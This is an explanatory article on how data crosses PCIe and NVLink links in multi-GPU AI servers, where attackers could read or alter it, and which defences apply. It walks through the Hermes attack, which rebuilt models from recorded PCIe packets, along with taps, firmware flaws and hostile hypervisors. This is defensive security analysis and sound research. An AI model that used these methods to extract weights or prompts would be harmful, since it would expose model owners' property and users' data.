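# Interception and modification of PCIe and NVLink traffic in multi-GPU AI systems

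## What data moves between the processors, and over which links?

A large AI model usually runs on several graphics processors (GPUs). Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not fit in one GPU's memory, and even when they do, several GPUs produce answers faster. The GPUs exchange intermediate results throughout a computation, while the host machine's central processors (CPUs) send them weights, user input and commands. Inside a machine, most of this traffic travels over PCIe and NVLink. PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express) is the standard packet-based link between a CPU and devices such as GPUs and network cards. NVLink is a faster link that NVIDIA developed for traffic between its own GPUs, and NVSwitch chips connect many NVLinks so that every GPU can reach every other.

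Interception means reading this traffic in transit, and modification means altering it. Either becomes a practical concern when the owner of a model or of the data does not control the hardware, as with a rented cloud server or a licensed model that runs at a customer's site. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, on an unprotected machine, the prompts, generated text, weights and the model's cached working state are all in plaintext in host memory and on the links. Encrypting the links can remove much of this exposure but adds overhead, and how much needs to be encrypted depends on what data crosses each link.

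### Inside an eight-GPU server

AI data centres commonly use servers with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's DGX B200, from the Blackwell generation, has two Intel Xeon CPUs, eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, and two NVSwitches. Eight ConnectX-7 network cards connect the server to others in a cluster, and two BlueField-3 cards connect it to the storage and management networks. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer, lets administrators manage the server remotely. The DGX H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, has a similar design but four NVSwitches.

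A multi-GPU server has two overlapping networks, PCIe and NVLink. The PCIe network is a tree that starts at the root complex, the part of a CPU that sends and receives PCIe packets. It branches out to GPUs, network cards and storage drives, often through PCIe switches, which forward packets from one port to another. According to NVIDIA, a conventional server with two CPUs, eight L40-type GPUs and five network cards has two to four of these switches. NVIDIA's newer ConnectX-8 network card has a PCIe switch built in. In the DGX B200, GPUs 0 to 3 are grouped with one CPU and GPUs 4 to 7 with the other, and each GPU has its own cluster network card.

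The NVLink network connects only GPUs and NVSwitches. Each H100 links to all four NVSwitches in its server, so any GPU can exchange data with any other at the full NVLink rate, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists that rate as 900 GB/s per GPU for Hopper and 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell, counting both directions. The H100's PCIe Gen 5 connection provides 128 GB/s, counted the same way.

Many servers have no NVLink. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026) describes a machine with four RTX PRO 6000 cards in which all traffic between GPUs crosses the PCIe network. This traffic may pass through shared PCIe switches, the CPUs' root complexes or the boundary between two CPUs' memory regions. On such a machine, PCIe also carries the traffic that a DGX server sends over NVLink.

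### A rack as one machine

Rack-scale systems extend the NVLink network across many enclosures. According to the user guide from NVIDIA (2025), the DGX GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two NVIDIA Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. Another nine trays hold two NVSwitch chips each. Every GPU has 18 NVLinks, one to each of the 18 switch chips, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*. An eight-GPU server houses its GPUs and switches in one chassis, but in the rack, NVLink traffic leaves the compute tray through connectors at the back, runs through cartridges of passive copper cable and enters a switch tray that has its own operating system and management controller. InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, connects the racks to each other.

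NVIDIA's Grace CPU and its successor, Vera, connect to their GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that NVIDIA rates at 900 GB/s in the Blackwell generation and 1,800 GB/s in the Rubin generation. Data from host memory can therefore reach a GPU without crossing an ordinary PCIe link, although PCIe still serves network cards and drives. The Rubin rack still has 72 GPUs and nine switch trays, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes, but doubles the NVLink rate per GPU to 3,600 GB/s.

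### How a packet finds its data

GPUs and network cards move data by direct memory access, in which the device itself reads from or writes to memory elsewhere in the machine. The CPU only tells the device where the data is and how much to move. PCIe carries these transfers in transaction layer packets (TLPs). *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a study of model theft through PCIe traffic, describes a TLP format with a 16-byte header and a payload of up to 512 bytes.

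A write takes one packet, with the destination address in the header, followed by the data. A read takes a request packet and at least one completion packet. To fetch part of a weight file from host memory, for example, a GPU sends a read request containing the address, the length, an identifier for the GPU and a number called the tag. The host side returns a completion containing the data and the same identifier and tag. The GPU may have many requests open at once, and completions may arrive out of order, so it needs the tag to match each completion to its request and determine where the data belongs.

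The completion does not repeat the full memory address. On its own, it is a block of up to 512 bytes that could belong anywhere in the file, so anyone working from a log of PCIe packets has to match completions to read requests, as the GPU does. Zhu and colleagues did this in their experiments, using the tag to merge each read request with its completion.

NVLink also sends data in packets, though NVIDIA has published less about them. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) drew on an NVIDIA white paper for the packet format of the link's first generation and inferred the format of the second from performance counters. In both, a packet carries between 32 and 256 bytes of payload, plus a header and metadata. A GPU that reads another GPU's memory sends a small request, and the other GPU returns the data. Programs can copy a whole buffer between GPUs this way, or use an address in another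 GPU's memory and leave the transfer to the hardware. Hopper and later GPUs use newer generations of NVLink, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### Loading the weights

The arithmetic below uses a model with 70 billion weights in a 16-bit format. At two bytes each, the weights come to 140 GB.

The model's weights start on a drive or a storage server, pass into host memory, and go from there to the GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, this last stage runs over PCIe. If each GPU takes one eighth of the model, it receives 17.5 GB. PCIe Gen 5 offers 64 GB/s in one direction, so this transfer would take a little under 0.3 seconds, though reading from storage is usually slower. The entire model crosses PCIe during loading, split over eight links, in at least 270 million packets if each carries a 512-byte payload.

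The host also uses PCIe to send each GPU the code of its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic), and then commands to copy data and launch those kernels. It keeps sending commands for as long as the model runs.

### Summing gradients across GPUs

Once the weights are loaded, most of the traffic between GPUs comes from collective operations, which are exchanges involving every GPU in a group. The most important is the all-reduce, in which each GPU starts with a same-length array of numbers and ends with the sum of all the arrays.

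In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and computes gradients from its own share of the examples. The gradients contain one number per weight, which indicates how that weight should change. The GPUs add up their gradients before updating their weights, so that all copies of the model stay identical.

An all-reduce can consist of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, as *The Big Send-off* (2025) notes. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) gives an example of three GPUs in a logical ring, each sending only to the next. Each GPU splits its gradients into three chunks, a, b and c.

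1. GPU 0 sends its chunk a to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends its b to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its c to GPU 0. Each receiver adds the chunk to its own version of it.
2. Each GPU passes on the partial sum that it has just formed, and the receiver again adds its own values. GPU 0 now holds the complete sum for b, GPU 1 for c and GPU 2 for a. This ends the reduce-scatter: the sums are complete, but they lie scattered over the ring.
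3. In two more steps the GPUs pass the finished sums around the ring until each has all three. This is the all-gather.

A single link in the ring carries one GPU's own gradients at first, then partial sums, then finished sums.

With N GPUs and arrays of S bytes, each chunk has S/N bytes, and each half of the operation takes N − 1 steps. Every GPU therefore sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × S bytes.

The example model's gradients, in the same 16-bit format, also take up 140 GB. With eight GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 GB per training step and receives the same amount. The table shows how long sending this amount would take at each link's nominal one-way rate.

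| Link | Rate in one direction | Time to send 245 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen 5 | 64 GB/s | 3.8 s |
| NVLink, Hopper | 450 GB/s | 0.54 s |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 0.27 s |
| NVLink, Rubin | 1,800 GB/s | 0.14 s |

Real transfers are slower than these rates, and training software hides part of the wait by computing during the transfer. Still, a training run repeats the step many thousands of times, which is why a separate GPU-to-GPU network is worth having. NVSwitches also contain circuits that do part of the summing on the data they forward. NVIDIA claims that in the Rubin generation this cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the software settings.

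Plain data-parallel training sends no weights between GPUs during a step, but this changes when the copies of the model no longer fit in memory. ZeRO, a method that *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) mentions, can partition the model across the GPUs without reducing the computation each performs. Each GPU then stores only an eighth of the weights. To work on a layer, it collects that layer's missing weights from the other GPUs with an all-gather, then discards them afterwards. In the usual form of full sharding, the GPUs gather the weights once on the forward pass and again on the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. Each of these three operations makes a GPU send 7/8 × 140 = 122.5 GB, for a total of 367.5 GB per step. This matters for interception because the complete set of weights crosses the GPU-to-GPU links at every training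 step, whereas an ordinary inference server moves it only at start-up.

### Which route a collective takes

Software decides which physical link carries a given exchange. On NVIDIA hardware, that software is mostly NCCL, the company's communication library. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the library's choices in the source code of version 2.19.1. Within one server, NCCL uses NVLink where it exists. Without NVLink, one GPU can read or write another's memory directly over PCIe. Where direct access is unavailable or slow, typically between GPUs that belong to different CPUs, NCCL may place the data in host memory, where the receiving side picks it up. On some machines with several CPUs, it sends data between two GPUs in the same server out through one network card and back in through another.

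Data moves between servers through their network cards. With suitable hardware, a card can read GPU memory directly, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA), and the data crosses PCIe only on its way from the GPU to the card. With ordinary network sockets, the data is first copied to host memory. One of NCCL's protocols for small messages also requires a buffer in host memory, even on a fast network, because the CPU has to check the buffer to see whether the data is ready. The same gradients can therefore travel over NVLink, over PCIe or through host memory, depending on the hardware and the message size.

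### Answering a prompt

During inference, when a trained model is in use, GPUs send each other much more data over the links between them than the model's input and output contain. The prompt reaches the GPUs over PCIe as a list of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, at a few bytes each. The output tokens go back the same way.

When a model is too large or too slow for one GPU, operators commonly use tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every layer. A transformer layer has an attention block, which relates each token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which splits the first weight matrix in each block by columns and the second by rows. Each GPU can then work through both matrices without data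 from the others, but it produces only a partial result, and an all-reduce adds these results together. *Megatron-LM* (2019), which introduced this scheme for transformers, needs two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass, one for each block, and two more on the backward pass in training.

The numbers that the GPUs add up here are activations, the model's intermediate results for each token. Suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that 8,192 numbers represent each token between layers. One all-reduce then handles 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes per token. Two all-reduces in each of 80 layers make 160, and 160 × 16,384 bytes is about 2.6 MB per token. In a ring of eight GPUs each one sends 1.75 times that, or 4.6 MB. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would make each GPU send about 4.6 GB, although the prompt itself takes up only a few kilobytes. (The factor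 of 1.75 is a guide at best, since NCCL picks its algorithm partly by message size and does not always use a ring.)

Other ways of dividing a model produce different traffic. Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs, so only the activations at each boundary have to move, 16 KB per token in this example. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, each token's activations travel to the GPUs with its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Every GPU may exchange data with every other GPU at the same time, in amounts that depend on the tokens.

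For attention, the model also stores key and value vectors for every token so far, so that it does not have to compute them again. This KV cache grows with the conversation and normally stays in the memory of the GPU that computed it. Some services use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, and the cache then moves from the first group to the second. The cloud provider Vultr's *Hardware Overview* lists this transfer as one use of NVLink in its B200 servers. Operators can also move the cache to host memory when GPU memory runs short, over PCIe in an eight-GPU server with Intel CPUs or over NVLink-C2C in a Grace or Vera rack.

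### Checksums, encryption and proof of identity

PCIe detects errors caused by electrical noise and other accidents. The sender attaches a checksum to each packet, and if the receiver computes a different value, it requests the packet again. The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because its formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who alters a packet can compute a correct checksum for the altered version. The checksum also leaves the data readable.

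Protection against an attacker requires a key that only the two ends have. NVIDIA uses the AES-GCM cipher for PCIe traffic between a protected CPU environment and a GPU. AES-GCM uses the key to encrypt the message and to compute an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the encrypted message. (This tag is unrelated to the one that matches PCIe requests to completions.) The receiver recomputes the authentication tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. Without the key, an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for an altered message.

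An attacker could still record a valid message and send it again later. To prevent this, both ends keep a message counter and feed its value into the cipher, so an old message fails the check once the counter has advanced. The counter also keeps the sender from using the same input value twice under one key, which would make AES-GCM unsafe. A repeated value can reveal how two messages relate to each other and help an attacker forge tags.

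Encrypting a link is of little use if the attacker controls one of its ends. In a cloud, the customer's software runs in a virtual machine (VM), and the provider's hypervisor, the program that manages VMs, can normally read all of the VM's memory. A confidential VM prevents this because the CPU encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and isolates the VM from the rest of the host. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV and Arm's CCA as technologies of this type. A discrete GPU is outside this protection unless the hardware extends it over the links to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing does that for PCIe, and for NVLink to a degree that depends on the GPU generation.

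The customer also needs to distinguish a real confidential VM, with a real GPU attached, from an imitation, and attestation makes this possible. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software or firmware it has loaded, then signs a report of the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected value before sending any weights or data. The customer therefore trusts the chip makers instead of the cloud operator, though Wang and Oswald observe that the chip makers' designs are difficult for anyone to analyse and prove secure.

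## Where could an attacker read or change the traffic?

A customer who rents a server controls little of the hardware that the data passes through. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, ranks attackers from those with remote access to a service up to those with physical access to the hardware, and notes that a platform's owner may have both privileged software access and physical access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) distinguishes three positions from which an attacker could steal model weights: another host or virtual machine on the same infrastructure, another customer's GPU on the same fabric, and a person at the server. Each position covers several places in the machine, which differ in the access they require and the traces an intruder leaves.

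### An analyser on a PCIe slot

An attacker can tap PCIe traffic with a PCIe analyser. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes these analysers as common across the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips and test compliance with the standard. The analyser connects between the host and the device, records everything on the copper lines and decodes it into readable form. Hardware that sits in the signal path is called an interposer. An attacker could also build one into a riser, the small board or cable that moves a slot to another part of the case. Either way, someone has to open the server and usually shut it down.

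An attacker at a GPU's slot could record weights as they load, then kernels, commands, prompts and output. Zhu and colleagues' Hermes attack showed that such a recording can be enough to rebuild a model. A tap between the CPU and a PCIe switch would collect host traffic for every GPU below that switch but miss transfers between two devices under it, because the switch forwards those packets directly. In a DGX server the GPUs are modules on a baseboard, so a standard slot interposer would not fit. Servers with ordinary GPU cards are easier to tap, and those without NVLink also expose traffic between GPUs.

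Storage limits what a tap can collect. A PCIe Gen 5 slot carries up to 128 GB/s across both directions, or 7.7 TB per minute. However, loading the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example sends only 17.5 GB to each of eight GPUs, and it happens at a predictable time, when the service starts, so an attacker who wants the weights needs to record only briefly.

An ordinary analyser only records traffic. To change data, an interposer would have to receive each packet, alter it, compute a new checksum and send it on at full link speed. This is harder to engineer than recording, but nothing in unencrypted PCIe prevents it.

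Software at either end has no reliable way to detect a well-made passive tap. An unexplained outage, an alarm from a case-intrusion sensor or an unfamiliar part found during an inspection is more likely to reveal one. A poor tap may weaken the signal enough to cause more transmission errors or make the link settle at a lower speed. NVIDIA classes interposers on PCIe and on the memory bus as basic physical attacks, which its confidential computing mode is meant to defeat. The mode does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of opening a chip package to probe the connections inside.

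### A malicious PCIe device

PCIe sends each packet along a path of point-to-point links to its destination, so a card in a neighbouring slot cannot normally observe a GPU's traffic. However, a malicious device could use direct memory access to read weights or prompts from host memory, or to overwrite them before the GPU reads them.

The main obstacle is the IOMMU, which checks the address in each device request against tables maintained by the operating system or hypervisor. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU can normally reach only the memory of its assigned VM and any addresses that the hypervisor has configured in the IOMMU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP further restrict devices to pages that a confidential VM has marked as shared.

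Requests between devices under the same PCIe switch may bypass the CPU and therefore its IOMMU. A switch can redirect them to the CPU for checking, but operators may turn this off because the detour slows direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. In that case, a malicious card might access the memory that a GPU exposes on PCIe. This follows from how PCIe routes packets, but a server's exposure depends on its settings.

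An attacker may not need to add a card if one already in the server has a flaw. In September 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council issued an advisory that included CVE-2025-23256, a flaw in the management interface of NVIDIA's BlueField network cards. Someone with local access could use it to change the card's configuration without authorisation. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported no ongoing attacks at the time. Controlling the card could be valuable in itself, because it handles gradients and activations on their way to other servers.

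A newly added card normally appears in the system's list of PCIe devices, and the IOMMU can log the requests it blocks. A compromised card that belongs in the server is expected on that list, so the operator would have to detect the compromise by checking the card's firmware or noticing unusual traffic.

### PCIe switches and retimers

A PCIe switch forwards each packet according to its header. Malicious firmware on the switch might copy packets, redirect them or change their contents, if the switch gives firmware that much control over its data path. The usual checksum would not expose a change, because it covers only one link and the switch computes a new one for the next.

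A retimer receives a signal that has weakened over a long board trace or cable and sends out a clean copy. Every bit passes through it, but it has little need to interpret or store packets. Malicious retimer firmware could therefore corrupt data more easily than it could find and change one particular weight.

An attacker who compromises either chip still has to get the stolen data out. Many such chips have a slow management connection for settings and status. At 400 kilobits per second, a common speed for management buses in servers, sending 17.5 GB over this connection would take about four days, even without overhead. A compromised switch could send copies much faster over PCIe, but the attacker would need a second device to receive them, and the extra traffic might show up in performance counters.

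Vulners' *CVE-2025-33242* describes a recent flaw in a part close to this position, the "CX8 MCU" in NVIDIA's HGX and DGX B300 systems. (HGX is the GPU board that NVIDIA supplies for other companies' servers.) The part is presumably the microcontroller for the ConnectX-8, a network card with a built-in PCIe switch. An attacker with high privileges could modify unsupported registers, which might cause denial of service or data tampering. The severity rating lists no effect on confidentiality, and access to those registers does not necessarily mean that an attacker could edit a customer's packets as they pass through.

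### Why NVLink is harder to tap

In an eight-GPU server, NVLink runs through traces in the baseboard, with no slot where an attacker could insert an analyser. In a GB200 rack, it leaves the compute trays through connectors and copper cartridges. These connectors are easier for an attacker to reach than buried traces, but 1,296 links (18 for each of the 72 GPUs) are packed into the back of the rack.

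NVLink signals are much faster than PCIe signals on each wire. A PCIe Gen 5 slot spreads 64 GB/s in each direction over 16 lanes, or 32 gigabits per second per lane. A Blackwell NVLink carries 50 GB/s in each direction over two pairs of wires, or 200 gigabits per second per pair. At that speed, even a small added connection can distort the signal, so a tap must read the data while leaving the signal clean enough for the GPU to read too.

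An attacker who captured a clean signal would still have to decode it. PCIe is a published standard, and commercial analysers exist for it. NVLink is proprietary, so Zhang and colleagues had to infer part of its packet format. Decoding NVLink would be much easier for someone with NVIDIA's internal documents or test equipment.

Recording all of one GPU's NVLinks would also take a lot of storage. A hypothetical recorder with 256 GB of fast memory could hold two seconds of traffic from a full PCIe Gen 5 slot, but only 0.14 seconds of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink traffic and 0.07 seconds of a Rubin GPU's. A single NVLink is easier to record because it carries 100 GB/s in both directions combined, less than a PCIe slot, but it would yield only a fragment of the data. In the earlier example of fully sharded training, each GPU receives 122.5 GB of weights in one all-gather. If the weights are spread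 evenly over 18 links, a tap on one link would collect 6.8 GB.

These obstacles make a physical tap expensive, but they do not protect the traffic cryptographically, and a well-funded attacker with long access to the machine might overcome them. In discussing physical interception, Jain and colleagues cite the Hermes experiment, which used PCIe. It supports their concern about buses in general but does not show that anyone can do the same with NVLink.

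### NVSwitches and the software that configures them

An attacker who compromised the NVSwitch firmware could, in principle, read or change NVLink traffic without tapping the wires. The firmware could read unencrypted packets and, where the switches do part of the summing for collective operations, return false sums.

An attacker could also target the software that configures the fabric. This software sets the routes through the switches and can divide the GPUs into partitions so that different customers cannot reach each other. An attacker with administrator rights might weaken this separation or place another GPU in the victim's partition. Jain and colleagues argue that another customer's GPU on the same NVLink fabric could gain access to a neighbour's memory or traffic. They base this on how clusters share the fabric and describe the GPU's visibility as potential. An attacker would also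 have to get past the GPUs' own controls on memory access.

Several recent flaws affected this part of the system. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes one of them, a misconfiguration of a component called the LS10 in HGX and DGX systems. It could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access, and the entry lists denial of service as the result. The entry does not explain whether the LS10 is the NVSwitch. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists affected versions for both Hopper and Blackwell and records no known exploitation. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23302* rates the severity at 4.2 out of 10, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. By that rating, the flaw did not expose customers' data, although debug access can be powerful on any chip.

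Switch operating systems have had more serious problems. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's notice of 24 February 2026 about flaws in NVOS and Cumulus Linux, two operating systems for its switches. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) describes one flaw, rated 8.0 in severity, that could let a user with few privileges inject a command and gain higher privileges. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-33180* lists the DGX GB200 and the GB300 NVL72 rack among the affected products.

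In August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another NVOS flaw, in the login system. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NVOS SSH Auth Path Bypass in PKA-Only Mode* (2026) explains that an administrator who had restricted logins to cryptographic keys could inadvertently enable a second way to log in. If the administrator had also left the default password unchanged, someone on a neighbouring network might gain access. The flaw is rated as having a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a corrected version of NVOS for the GB300. That version presumably runs on the rack's NVLink switch trays.

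Both NVOS flaws have a stated impact of escalation of privileges, meaning control of the switch's operating system. An attacker with that control might be able to change routes or disable links. Copying customer data would require more than that control, because the switch chips forward packets in hardware, faster than the tray's small management processor could record them. Operators could look for changed routes, altered partitions, unexpected restarts and unfamiliar logins.

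### The baseboard management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can update a server's firmware, open a remote console and switch the machine on and off, even when the main operating system is not running. The host, not the BMC, normally handles weights and gradients, but an attacker can use the BMC to take control of the host.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws and nine working exploits in BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which many server makers use. One flaw allowed an attacker to run code before logging in. Once NVIDIA's security researchers controlled the BMC, they used its remote console to change how the host started and gained access to its operating system without a password. They also used the BMC to write to the memory chip that holds the host's boot settings and turn off Secure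 Boot, the check that blocks unapproved boot software.

Eight-GPU HGX boards have a second controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC). In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of CVE-2024-0114, which allowed a BMC administrator to become an administrator of the HMC on Hopper boards. NVIDIA fixed it in firmware 1.6.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, with high impact ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In both cases the attacker must already control the BMC. Both flaws are listed as allowing information disclosure and data tampering, but neither description specifies whether this extends to weights or prompts.

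Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode close every management path to customer data, give the baseboard management controller (BMC) only anonymous information about the card's health, and disable JTAG, a common debugging interface. This is NVIDIA's description of its own design, and these protections apply only when the mode is on.

Eclypsium's *BTS #54* identifies CVE-2024-54085 as the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The listing is evidence that attackers have attacked BMCs, but not that anyone has used one to steal a model. InfoQ (2026) reports that a compromised BMC could let an attacker stay in a server, hidden from ordinary security tools, even after the owner reinstalls the operating system. NVIDIA recommends isolating BMCs on their own network and watching for changes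 in firmware, configuration and login behaviour. Logs of these changes are more trustworthy if the operator stores them outside the BMC.

### A hostile host or hypervisor

The operator of an ordinary server can use the hypervisor to read or change weights and prompts in host memory while the VM runs, as well as any GPU-to-GPU traffic that NCCL routes through host memory. NVLink data bypasses host memory, but it starts and ends in GPU memory, which a program that controls the GPU driver may be able to reach over PCIe.

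Jain and colleagues describe an attack, TunnelS, that used this kind of access. By their account, a host that played no part in the victim's work used driver modifications to copy the contents of GPU memory at high speed while PCIe was idle, without interrupting the model. They also cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used software package, as an example of how an outsider might first get into a host.

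Software can also observe the GPU's communications in detail. Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's confidential computing system by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and loading modified versions of its closed libraries. On an ordinary server, a malicious operator who controls the same software could record data before it reaches the GPU. In a confidential VM, the customer controls the driver, and the host memory used for transfers holds only encrypted data.

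A customer inside an ordinary VM is unlikely to notice interception from the host. The hypervisor controls what the VM can observe, and an attacker can read memory without slowing the program or changing its output. An operator investigating a rogue employee could examine administrator logs and driver versions, but those records help little when the operator is the attacker. For most attackers who can gain control of the host, doing so is much cheaper than using a hardware tap and exposes more data.

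### Signed firmware and secure boot

Signed firmware is the main barrier to firmware attacks on switches, controllers and GPUs. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip checks the signature before running the firmware. In secure boot, the check begins with code or a key built into the chip, and each approved stage then verifies the next.

Gu and colleagues traced how a Hopper GPU loads its firmware. A small processor called the Foundation Security Processor starts first, and the driver then sends it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures and launches the firmware only if they are valid. A hostile host can withhold the firmware or send different files, but it cannot make the GPU accept its own code without a valid signature or a flaw in the check. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur,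 the hardware also prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

The GPU's secure boot covers only the GPU. PCIe switches, NVSwitches and BMCs each need their own check, and the quality of those checks can vary. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw that let attackers install malicious BMC firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly found a way around the patch (Ivanov, 2025). They also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, which they could use to bypass the BMC's root of trust, the component on which the other checks depend. Ivanov was still following the problem a year after the first disclosure (*Have you patched?*, 2026).

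A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but approved firmware can still have flaws. The UAE Cyber Security Council's March 2025 alert also covered CVE-2024-0141, which let a customer with ordinary GPU access write to an unsupported register through the GPU's own firmware and cause a denial of service. An attacker might also reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the chip blocks downgrades. Attestation can reveal the old version to the customer. Signatures don't protect against an administrator who misuses a legitimate login, as in the NVOS case, or against a passive tap, which needs no change to the server's firmware.

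## What could an eavesdropper reconstruct from captured traffic?

The Hermes attack rebuilt working models from recorded PCIe packets, even though the recordings don't label which blocks are a layer's weights and which are commands. Zhu and colleagues released the attack as a preprint in 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

### How Hermes rebuilt a model

The attack targets a model that a vendor licenses to customers and installs on their premises, for example in a surveillance system. A customer's employee might want to copy the model to avoid the yearly fee. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the vendor had secured the host with measures such as disk encryption and secure boot, and that nobody else used the GPU. They also assumed that the attacker could open the machine and put a PCIe analyser between the host and the GPU, but knew nothing about the model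 beforehand.

NVIDIA does not publish the format of the commands that its driver sends to the GPU, so the attacker first has to work it out. The traffic also does not include layer types, because the host software resolves them before it sends anything. Most packets are unrelated to the model. When a small network for reading handwritten digits classified one image, the analyser recorded 1,077,756 data packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. The rest came from tasks such as setting up the GPU and synchronising it with the CPU. Across their experiments, Zhu and colleagues needed 1 to 2 per cent of the packets.

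The attack has two phases. In the offline phase, the attacker studies known models on their own machine. Zhu and colleagues recorded these models' PCIe traffic while NVIDIA's profiling tool logged the GPU's activity, then matched the two records to learn the format of the commands that move data and those that launch kernels. They also built a database linking each kernel's machine code to a type of layer. The database works for unknown models because most AI software takes its kernels from NVIDIA's standard libraries, so the same type of layer usually runs the same code.

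In the online phase, the attacker records the victim's model while it loads and processes a single input. The reconstruction then goes as follows.

1. The attacker puts the packets in order, matches completions to read requests and discards everything except the two useful kinds of command.
2. Each launch command contains the address of a kernel's code, along with the addresses of its inputs and outputs. Where one kernel's output is another's input, the two are connected. Following these connections gives the structure of the network.
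3. The attacker looks up each kernel's code in the database to find the type of layer. Settings such as the size of a filter are among the kernel's arguments.
4. To find a layer's weights, the attacker takes the address from which the kernel reads them and searches backwards for the command that put data there.

The last step was harder because the software often copied weights to a second place in GPU memory before using them, and this copy never crossed PCIe. However, the host triggered each copy with a command that did cross PCIe, so Zhu and colleagues could trace the weights back to the original transfer.

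They tested the attack on three consumer graphics cards (a GeForce GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti), one at a time, with three small image classifiers. Each rebuilt network had the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images, whichever card they used (see table).

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Accuracy of original and copy | Time to rebuild (GT 730, 1080 Ti, 2080 Ti) |
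|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5, 8, 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 17, 11, 12 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6, 9, 10 minutes |

The copies lacked dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training but do nothing when the finished model runs. The attack also cannot recover training settings such as the learning rate, because a finished model does not use them. These omissions do not affect someone who only wants to run the stolen model.

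### What addresses and timing reveal

Hermes depends on reading the data inside the packets. An earlier paper, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020), showed how much an attacker could learn without that data. The attacker observes when kernels start and finish and how much data moves over PCIe. The attacker also monitors the bus between the GPU and its memory, and records the address and time of each read and write.

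Types of layer differ in how long they take to run and how much data they read and write. These clues are noisy, so Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition, where software uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. They trained a recogniser on randomly generated networks to predict the sequence of layers. They found the connections between layers by checking which layers read from addresses that earlier layers had written to, and they estimated each layer's dimensions from the amount of data.

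On familiar designs, the recogniser's error rate was 2 per cent for VGG16 and about 13 per cent for the more complicated NASNet, based on how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the sequence. The recovered structure also helped with an attack that slightly alters an image to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. Images designed using networks with the recovered structure fooled the target 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 per cent for images designed using unrelated networks.

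Hu and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tool on a K40 GPU to produce the information that a bus tap would provide, without tapping a bus, and they recovered no weights. On current data-centre GPUs, the memory is inside the same package as the processor, so the memory bus would be much harder to tap than PCIe. The result from Hu and colleagues still matters for encrypted links, because encryption does not hide the timing or volume of traffic.

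### From image classifiers to language models

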